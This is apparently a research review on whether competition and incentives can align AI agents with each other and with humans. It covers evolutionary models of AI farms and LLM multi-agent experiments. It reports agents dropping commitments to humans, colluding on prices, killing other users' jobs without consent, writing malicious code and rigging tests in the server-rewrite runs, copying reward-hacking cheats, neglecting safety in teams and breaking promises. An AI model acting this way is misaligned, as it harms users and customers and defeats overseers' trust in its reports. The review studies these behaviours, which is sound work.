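Half the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms, and making beer takes both crops. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, each reads the other's principles, and they make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Some farms die, and the others take over the vacant places in proportion to the beer they invested in expansion. Each new farm inherits the principles of the farm that took over the place.

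Let *μ*(*x*) be the share of farms with principles of type *x*, *f*(*x*) the average amount of beer that such a farm invests, and *f̄* the average over all farms. In a very large population, the shares change according to the replicator equation:

d*μ*(*x*)/d*t* = *μ*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *f̄*)/*f̄*

Types that invest more than average grow, and the rest shrink. Suppose each farm makes 1 unit of beer, everyone trades with everyone, and 99% of farms give half their beer to humans while 1% give nothing. Average investment, *f̄*, is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. The selfish farms' share at first grows at a rate of (1 − 0.505)/0.505, or 98% per average farm lifetime, so farms that give to humans and trade with everyone soon disappear.

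A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers of another type can't displace it. An all-selfish population is stable because a generous newcomer invests less than its neighbours, and a newcomer that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

### Refusing to trade with selfish farms

Generous farms could defend themselves by trading only with farms that also give to humans. A few selfish newcomers would then get almost no beer. But some farms may give to humans and still trade with anyone. As long as every farm gives, these lenient farms do just as well as the strict ones, so their numbers can drift upwards. When selfish farms appear, the lenient farms do better than the strict ones because they turn down fewer partners. Once there are enough lenient farms, selfish farms can find partners again.

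A second rule, against trading with lenient farms, doesn't solve the problem, because farms can drop this rule without penalty, and then others can drop the first. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules fails this way, starting with the last rule, because nobody enforces it.

A self-referential rule closes this gap. Farms that follow it, called "norm enforcers", give to humans and trade only with farms that follow the same rule. A farm that breaks any part of the rule loses all its partners except other deviants. If enforcers give humans a share *s* of their beer and deviants make up a share *ε* of all farms, enforcers invest (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*) on average and deviants invest at most *ε*. With *s* = 0.5, enforcers invest more as long as deviants are less than a third of the population, so a population of enforcers is evolutionarily stable.

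Chassang points out that conditions are harder here than in human societies. A human group that punishes free riders may do better than its neighbours, because its members help one another. Beer given to humans doesn't help any farm, so a group of farms that enforced the same discipline but gave humans nothing would grow faster than a group that gave them beer.

### Why the rule fails under repeated mutation

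The test of evolutionary stability involves one small group of newcomers. In reality, deviants keep appearing, and in a finite population luck can carry them past one-third. Chassang models this with *N* farms, one of which is replaced at a time. Occasionally a farm switches from enforcing to selfish or back, with equal probability. If switches are very rare, the population is nearly always all of one type, and its long-run behaviour depends on how likely a single newcomer is to take over:

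- One selfish farm among enforcers takes over with probability 1/(2 − *s*)^(*N* − 1).
- One enforcer among selfish farms takes over with probability ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1).

With *s* = 0.5 and ten farms, these probabilities are 2.6% and 0.005%. Selfish farms have the advantage once they exceed a third of the population, but enforcers need more than two-thirds because giving gifts slows them down. The long-run share of enforcers is (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)/(1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)), which here is 1/513, or about 0.2%.

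In a larger population, the long-run share is even smaller but takes much longer to reach. Among 100 enforcers, a single selfish farm has a chance of about 1 in 270 quadrillion of taking over. If deviants appeared one at a time, the enforcers would in practice last forever. A faster collapse requires many deviants at once, or changes that weaken the rule more often than they restore it. Chassang considers the second possibility likely, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to recover its exact wording.

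### One hundred simulated farms

Chassang also ran the game with agents built on a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. A farm's principles were a list of at most ten short rules. This list was also the agent's only memory, so the agent had to use it to record which seeds grew best. In every round, 40 farms died and were replaced by new ones. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one rule from scratch, using only the events of the last round. Then every agent revised its whole list to include what it had learned. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up evolution.

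All farms in a run started with the same principles. Altruists had a rule to return at least 50% of their beer to humans. Enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers had a further rule to refuse partners that lacked a rule like this one. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting point.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
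|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms gave humans about 6% of their beer, whichever principles they started with. If the altruists had kept giving half, humans would have received about 8,500 units over the whole run. Norm enforcers gave a larger share than enforcers, but they rejected so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer.

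The agents rarely decided outright to stop giving. Many lists still mentioned humans at the end, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about seeds and growth. The starting rules also allowed giving to fall. Enforcers gave 50% but asked others to commit only 40%, so a farm that cut its gift to 40% could invest a fifth more and still be accepted everywhere.

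By the end, farms had nearly stopped giving but still refused a substantial share of trades. Chassang infers that the habit of rejecting partners outlasts the generosity it was meant to protect. AI agents could therefore keep policing one another long after this stopped benefiting humans.

### Giving only when it is safe

Norm enforcers do worst when they are few, because they turn away most partners and still give away half of what they make. Chassang therefore designed "pragmatic" enforcers, which adjust their behaviour to their share of the population. In one version, they trade with anyone and give nothing while they are a minority. Once they reach 50% of the population, they trade only with one another. They start giving at 85%, and the gift rises to half their beer at 95%.

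Such farms never invest less than selfish ones. When they make up 90% of the population, for example, they give a quarter of their beer and invest 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 on average, against 0.1 for selfish farms. With ten farms and the same rare switches as before, the population would be entirely pragmatic about 99% of the time. Chassang proves that, for any number of farms, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time, provided that pragmatic farms start excluding others only once they are a majority and start giving only once their share of the population passes a threshold. That threshold is two-thirds if the full gift is 50%.

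Simulated farms could not see the whole population, so Chassang told them what share of beer humans had received in the previous round. If it was above 40%, the pragmatic farms applied all their trading restrictions. Otherwise they required only that a partner give something. They returned at least half their beer when their partner was committed to giving, and 30% when it was not. Over ten runs, humans received 33.0% of the beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than from either kind of unconditional enforcer. The share of successful trades, 76.5%, was almost the same as for norm enforcers, so the pragmatic farms used their refusals more effectively. They also did best in ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and in single runs with OpenAI's older gpt-5-mini. However, their giving declined over time.

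Carlsmith discusses a more general version of this strategy in a 2025 talk. An agent with good values can do everything a ruthless rival does to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses them, so on this view good values are no handicap in competition. Carlsmith worries mainly about "locust-like" rivals, which want only to grow. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and an agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy them without giving up that use.

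Postponing the gift has a more immediate drawback for humans, who need food in the meantime. In the version above, they get nothing whenever pragmatic farms make up less than 85% of the population. And while those farms are a minority and their rule about giving is dormant, a farm that loses the rule is at no disadvantage. By the time conditions improve, few farms may still have it.

### Can agents read one another's principles?

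All these forms of enforcement assume that farms know their partners' principles. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, but that it is hard to check whether the model applies it to every decision. A thorough check might also expose trade secrets. In the simulation, farms chose partners based on what those partners had committed to give, not what they had actually given.

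A selfish farm could copy the enforcers' text but ignore it. If nearly all farms are enforcers that give half their beer to humans, an impostor that gives nothing invests twice as much as an enforcer after each successful trade. Enforcers would have to detect impostors in more than half of all meetings to keep them from spreading. If enforcers gave only 10%, detection in slightly more than 10% of meetings would be enough, so a modest human share is easier to protect than a large one, as with property rights.

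Even then, small departures are a problem. A farm that gives 49% instead of 50% invests 2% more, so enforcers would need to catch it in only about 2% of meetings, but it would be much harder to recognise. Ely and Szentes found the same weakness in market prices. A long series of such small cuts can end in no giving at all.

Farms could judge partners by their past conduct instead. That would bring the game closer to community enforcement, except that Chassang's farms don't plan ahead. They follow inherited rules, and a bad rule disappears only when the farms that follow it fail to expand. Real AI agents can anticipate punishment, which makes them easier to deter but also gives them a reason to hide what they do.

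Enforcement through trade also works only if agents need one another. Refusing to trade with a farm would not punish it if it could grow both barley and hops. Chassang accepts that the whole approach fails if production becomes heavily concentrated, as it could if AIs learned to merge.

### While AIs still need human help

Chassang's humans have nothing to offer the farms, but today people fund, repair and restart AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how AIs could therefore benefit from helping humans. Copies of one model share the same weights and data centres, so a single fault can disable them all, and people then choose which ones to restore. A line of AIs that puts some effort into helping humans grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better from such failures.

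Suppose a shared failure occurs in 10% of generations, helping reduces a copy's normal growth by 20%, and people restore only copies that helped. The lines that grow fastest in the long run are those in which half the copies help. A line without helpers would die out at the first failure. If people misjudge one copy in ten, the best share of helpers drops to 39%. If the AIs can also restore themselves about 35% as well as people can restore them, it drops to zero.

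People may also stop working out which AIs have been helpful, because this takes effort and each person benefits even if others do it. Tighter control doesn't solve the problem either. If people can't evaluate AIs accurately, very strong penalties can favour AIs that hide their behaviour over those that improve it, and alignment produced by restrictions may fade once the restrictions end. Lo and Zhao find that even where selection continues to favour some help, the amount may be less than humans need to survive.

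### Does competition produce values like ours?

In these models, serving humans is a disadvantage that competition tends to eliminate. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition also creates values, including many that we admire. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the rest. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

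People who cooperate can defeat those who fight alone. Millidge traces much of our morality to this advantage. Affection helps people keep allies, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Societies teach ideas such as justice and duty because these make cooperation easier. Competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons, and language models have already learned about ours from their training texts.

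An experiment with language models, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), gives this some support. Agents with different moral dispositions lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Over 20 runs in four settings, survival depended most on cooperation and mutual help, and selfish agents did badly.

Millidge does not expect this to happen under all conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and memories of how others have behaved. Their computing power must also be limited. "Thou shalt not steal" is a useful rule for someone who can't work out in every case whether a theft would go unpunished. An AI that could do the calculation each time might cooperate whenever that benefited it and have no such rule. AIs that could read one another's minds, or merge, would also have less use for values that exist to prevent cheating.

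Readers raised two main objections when the talk appeared online as *When does competition lead to recognisable values*. One was that cooperation for advantage isn't friendship, since a strategic agent will abandon an ally as soon as the alliance stops being useful. The other was that machines could have trust, reputation and alliances among themselves and leave humans out. Someone who appears to be Millidge conceded in a reply that such cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

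The second objection is more serious for human welfare. Like our ancestors, the simulated hunter-gatherers could return one another's help, but the humans in Chassang's simulations could not, and the farms' principles changed as a result. Millidge tentatively offers two remedies. The first is to connect human brains directly to the AI economy so that people can take part in it, which would address the objection if it were possible. The second is to align as many AIs as we can, so that the well-behaved majority will unite against the rest. But in Chassang's simulations, the rule to give to humans did not last even though every farm started with it.

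## Experiments with groups of AI agents that share work or resources

Chassang's farms started with rules about giving to humans. Most AI agents instead have a job to do, and they interact with other agents because they need the same budget, calendar or code. Some experiments give each agent its own goal, so they directly test whether self-interest can align agents with one another. In others the whole group has one goal, so any failure must have a cause other than self-interest.

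### A separate agent for each user

Paliskara and colleagues gave each simulated user a different goal but made them all draw on one limited resource. Depending on the setting, the users shared the overnight computing budget described earlier, a queue for merging software fixes before a release, a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking. Across 77 scenarios, the researchers compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. They ran most scenarios 20 times under each arrangement and tested up to five models in each setting.

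The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and software queue figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced was rebooked.

| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
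| **Software queue** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

These settings resemble a commons, such as a fishery where each boat keeps its own catch but all of them lose when the fish run out. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), but the budget was only 100 million. If an agent runs a job worth 1 to its user with tokens that another user needs for a job worth 5, its own user gains 1 and the other user loses 5. If every agent does this, all the users can end up worse off.

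Overuse explains part of the result. Larger teams scored lower, and the drop correlated most strongly with spending on jobs that never finished. But an agent trying to take as much as possible for its user would not sit idle, and the share of agents that ever did anything also fell, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

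The remedies also suggest that the agents were mostly failing to coordinate rather than fighting over the budget. Adding an agent to lead the Claude teams raised their scores at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. In the software queue, Opus 5 teams got about 97% of the achievable value once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. Agents determined to put their own users first would have had reason to ignore both the leader's advice and the release manager's priorities.

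In the group orders, the agent placing the order often checked out too early. Other agents had nearly always sent it the request, but it had read the request in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% without the block.

When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because someone was setting priorities.

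Simulated fisheries show a similar mixture of causes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in GovSim, an earlier simulation, most models failed to sustain a shared resource, mainly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse by language-model agents as a coordination failure that defeats the agents' own purposes, whereas the classical account treats it as individually rational.

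*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write and vote on the rules of their own fishery. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the catch could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. Self-interested agents can support a rule that leaves them all better off than having no rule, but no fishing rule could save all five when there was too little food.

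### When all the agents make the same choice

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each, a deadline and a choice of two servers, A and B. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to run in the final round, when A could process six jobs and B two. The researchers showed them all a record of a successful request to A.

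With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose server A in all 24 runs. Six finished their jobs in each run, and server B went unused. Choosing A was a mistake even for a selfish agent. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a 67% chance of finishing its job there and is certain to finish it at B. If seven agents choose A and two choose B, no agent gains by switching, and the group finishes eight jobs. So self-interest did not prevent the agents from using both servers. They had the same information and the same way of thinking, with nothing to indicate which of them should go to B.

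All five models in the study left some capacity unused. In the two models tested with private numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents spread their requests better when each had a different number, even with no instruction on how to use it. An arbitrary difference between agents can therefore help them coordinate, much as a focal point would.

Anthropic found similar conformity in other settings. When 30 copies of a model began work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents with no other way to coordinate tried to get their jobs into a system with limited capacity by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same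 moment.

Such conformity weakens Katja Grace's point that it would be hard to secretly organise a mass abandonment of the law, because copies that reach the same conclusion at the same time may not need to organise.

### Measuring coordination

Anthropic measured coordination in swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One measure was the share of proposed code changes that reached the main version. The other was code sharing, the proportion of the files an agent worked on that other agents had written. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

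Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned most of them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but did so by rarely touching each other's files. This resembles a crude system of property that reduced conflict but also limited collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 agents often shared files and still merged a high proportion of their changes. The games were bad in every case, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

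Agents did better when their work didn't depend on each other's. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, told to search only the core code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the methods complemented each other.

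Two further tests are relevant to reputation, which works only if agents notice who deceives them and share what they know. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options, and the facts favouring the better option were divided among the agents. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

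### Rival sellers and rival programmers

Anthropic also tested agents with opposing goals. Three to eight agents sold goods for which they all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition drives the price down to cost if the game is played only once. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding in the first round, with one writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed the direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

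The theory of repeated games allows for this result. If *n* sellers share a monopoly profit equally, a seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards. The cartel can therefore hold if δ, the value of the next round relative to this one, is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Competition is also an equilibrium, but the agents quickly settled on collusion, which earned them more. This aligned the agents with one another, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

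A truce was harder to reach among the three agents described earlier, which were told to rewrite the same server software in different languages. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Every model received the same orders, so the incompatible goals alone can't explain the difference.

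In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents replaced the fight with a tournament, which the fastest version of the software won. The losers then handed over the code as agreed. This kind of bargain fails in Powell's model, because a loser who can still fight has no reason to accept the result. The losers' compliance is evidence that a trained disposition can sustain a deal where incentives might not. But the agent programming in Rust had looked for tests that seemed neutral while favouring Rust, and the losers had abandoned their users' orders because of a contest the users knew nothing about. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

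### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also lead each other astray when their goals don't conflict. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

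When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

Incentives can't fully explain this result, though they may contribute, since agents that want acceptance learn from the record how to get it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, so part of the effect is probably imitation.

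Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In Kandori's model of a trading community, cheating spreads because victims retaliate, and fear of that spread deters traders from cheating in the first place. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread without victims or retaliation, so the spread gave agents no reason to stay honest.

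Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. But in the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

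Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The other models had the same instructions and records, so training probably explains much of the difference. However, Vaid notes that in another study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so ranking developers on this result would be premature.

### When nobody is responsible

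Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) also studied agents with a common goal in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models and usually about 30 runs of each arrangement. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

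Teams chose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Good behaviour by a single agent, or by a team on a different task, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would behave.

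Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

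These agents stuck to the parts that the manager had assigned them, as good instruction-followers do. They had no competing use for their time, so their behavior fits badly with economists' standard account of poor teamwork, in which each member bears the full burden of its own effort but shares the benefit with everyone else. Mutual reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short on the news task.

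Naming a safety lead works because the agents follow their instructions, not because it changes what any agent gains or loses. It therefore requires someone who can instruct all of them. A firm can instruct its own agents, but agents that belong to rival firms have no common manager, so incentives matter more for them.

### The same payoffs, but different behaviour

Laboratory games separate incentives from the other influences more cleanly, because researchers can change the payoffs and the models independently. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that benefits everyone. When the models played once, they captured only 7% of what they could have gained by cooperating. All except GPT-4o, the oldest model,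 nearly always defected.

The models did much better when they had reasons to cooperate. They captured 59% of the possible gain when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 80% when they could sign contracts that set payments for each action. In a simulated population where the models that earned more became more common, all three figures rose to 99% or more. The models' written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoffs. This is the best evidence here that incentives alone can align language-model agents with one another.

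Reputation worked much less well. When models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, they captured 32% of the gain. When they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, they captured 23%. The fuller record should help in theory, but these models apparently could not use it.

Cooperation between repeated partners in the prisoner's dilemma also stayed about the same whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. The theory doesn't predict a change over this range. With the payoffs in this game (2 each for mutual cooperation, 3 for cheating a cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection), cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignore the future. Only a test below 50% would show whether they respond to this incentive.

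Other results fit the theory less well. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that cooperation declined when agents could recall more past rounds, in games with a 99% chance of another round. In its three-player public goods game, a 50% chance would in theory have been enough to sustain full cooperation. Letting agents talk doesn't necessarily help either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models told to maximise their own payouts readily broke public promises in order to do so.

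Some models barely respond to payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open models in familiar games with altered payoffs. In one game, a player could accept a share of 100 points or reject it and receive 40, so a player maximizing its points would refuse any offer below 40. Only one model used that cutoff, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Two models moved their cutoffs in the wrong direction. In a prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, so the results are mainly a warning about cheap agents.

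Among stronger models, cooperation varies greatly by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and coordination games, but in the prisoner's dilemma, with identical payoffs, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

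The last round helps to show why models cooperate. The game had a known length of ten rounds, so defecting in the tenth carried no risk of retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a self-interested player building up trust might do. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, which the threat of retaliation can't explain. Affonso thinks training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for Claude, but can't rule out that the model doesn't reason backwards from the end. The frontier models played only one game against each fixed opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

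Instructions could weaken such a disposition. Affonso's prompts gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in games played once, where, as in a last round, the other player can't punish defection later. The two studies differ in other ways, but a user who tells an agent to get the best possible deal is giving it an instruction much closer to the one Tewolde and colleagues used.

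Developers can also change a model's disposition without meaning to. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. If a market's penalties were just strong enough to deter one generation of agents from cheating, cheating might therefore become widespread after a routine upgrade, under the same rules and payoffs.

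## Rules for agent markets: proposed mechanisms and their tests

A company can choose and retrain its own agents, but a market operator has to deal with whatever agents join. Economists think rules can still make these agents useful to one another, mainly because of how prices work.

Suppose many agents sell computing time. When more users want it, the price rises. Sellers then gain by supplying more, and agents with less urgent jobs gain by waiting until night. None of them has to know or care why the others want the computers. Competition keeps the price close to cost, and enforceable contracts let buyers pay in advance. Under ideal conditions the outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another. It may still be unfair, since someone with nothing to sell can starve.

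Markets can also be inefficient. One reason is external costs, which fall on people outside the deal. If an agent earns $10 from a job that uses $6 of electricity and does $7 of damage to the neighbours, it makes a profit of $4 while everyone together loses $3. A $7 tax on the job would make it unprofitable. Another reason is market power, which lets a seller with few rivals raise the price by selling less. Several sellers can also collude to do this.

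AI buyers may also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that shopping agents will sometimes misjudge what their users want. In a large market, independent mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But the mistakes don't cancel out if millions of people use a model that favours the same marketplace.

### How much two sellers produce

The 1838 Cournot model shows what market power and collusion cost. Firms choose how much to make, and the price adjusts until all their output sells. Suppose the price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is total output, and each unit costs 40 to make.

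Many small firms would keep expanding until the price fell to 40, at a total output of 120. With only two firms, making *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first earns (60 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2) × *q*₁. It earns the most by making 60 − *q*₂/2 units, and the second firm's best output follows the same rule, so each makes 40. If the two acted as one monopolist, they would make 60 units between them to maximise (60 − *Q*/2) × *Q*.

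| | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many competing firms** | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| **Two independent firms** | 80 | 60 | 800 |
| **Two colluding firms** | 60 | 70 | 900 |

Collusion is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. If one firm produces its agreed 30 units, the other maximizes its own profit by producing 45. It then earns about 1,013, and its partner's profit falls to 675. But if cheating ends the collusion for good, a firm will keep to the deal if it values profit in the next round at least 0.53 times as much as profit in the current round.

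### How software came to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied firms that set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action will earn in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the other, a period of low prices followed as punishment, and then prices gradually recovered.

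Such programs need long training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether this would happen in real markets. Language models removed much of that doubt because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues found that their agents also kept prices high. To find out why, they stopped runs partway and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, after which the agents set substantially higher prices. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so switching from posted prices to auctions does not solve the problem by itself.

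High prices alone don't prove that agents are enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money. Of nine language-model agents without special training, only one, built on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Most of the others followed rules of thumb. For example, multiplying all amounts of money by ten should not change how a strategic seller prices relative to the competitive level, but it did change how some of these agents priced.

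The remedy depends on whether the agents punish rivals that undercut them. A new seller could take customers from agents that never respond to price cuts, but a cartel that punishes would retaliate. Prices alone may not reveal which kind of agent is setting them. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied its last price, and the model learned to keep prices near the monopoly level but never learned to punish. Trained against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When copies of each version played each other, both versions could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second could enforce them, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

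Prices also depend on how a firm uses its model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings of simpler learning programs settled near cost. Language-model agents that saw every past price and set a new one each round could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved close to the competitive price when playing copies of themselves. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. A competition authority that inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

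Having sellers use different agents might limit collusion, depending on how the agents differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with the open model DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

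Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But those agents could not talk to each other. Anthropic's groups of three to eight sellers had a private channel and began colluding in the first round. Restricting communication between sellers may therefore matter as much as having many sellers.

### Public rules and fines

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing collusion with a public "governance graph", which lists every standing an agent can have, the evidence that moves it from one standing to another, and the penalties. An agent might go from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and could also earn back its good standing.

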